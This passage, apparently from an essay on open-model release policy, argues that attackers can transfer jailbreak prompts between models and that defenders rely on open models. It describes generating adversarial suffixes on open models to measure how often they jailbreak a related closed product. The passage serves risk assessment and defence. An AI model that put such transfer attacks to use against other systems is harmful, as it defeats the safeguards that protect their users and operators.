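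Withholding one open model would also do little to stop attackers who can choose from many others. Huang and colleagues' most successful prompt against GPT-4o came from a Llama model made by a different company. Defenders would lose a good deal, since researchers developed R2D2, circuit breakers and the draft-model guard on open models that they needed to retrain, read activations from or run cheaply.

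Developers have more reason to be cautious about releasing an open model when it is closely related to a closed product. Before release, they can measure the added risk by generating adversarial suffixes on the open model and on an unrelated one, then comparing how often each set jailbreaks the closed product.
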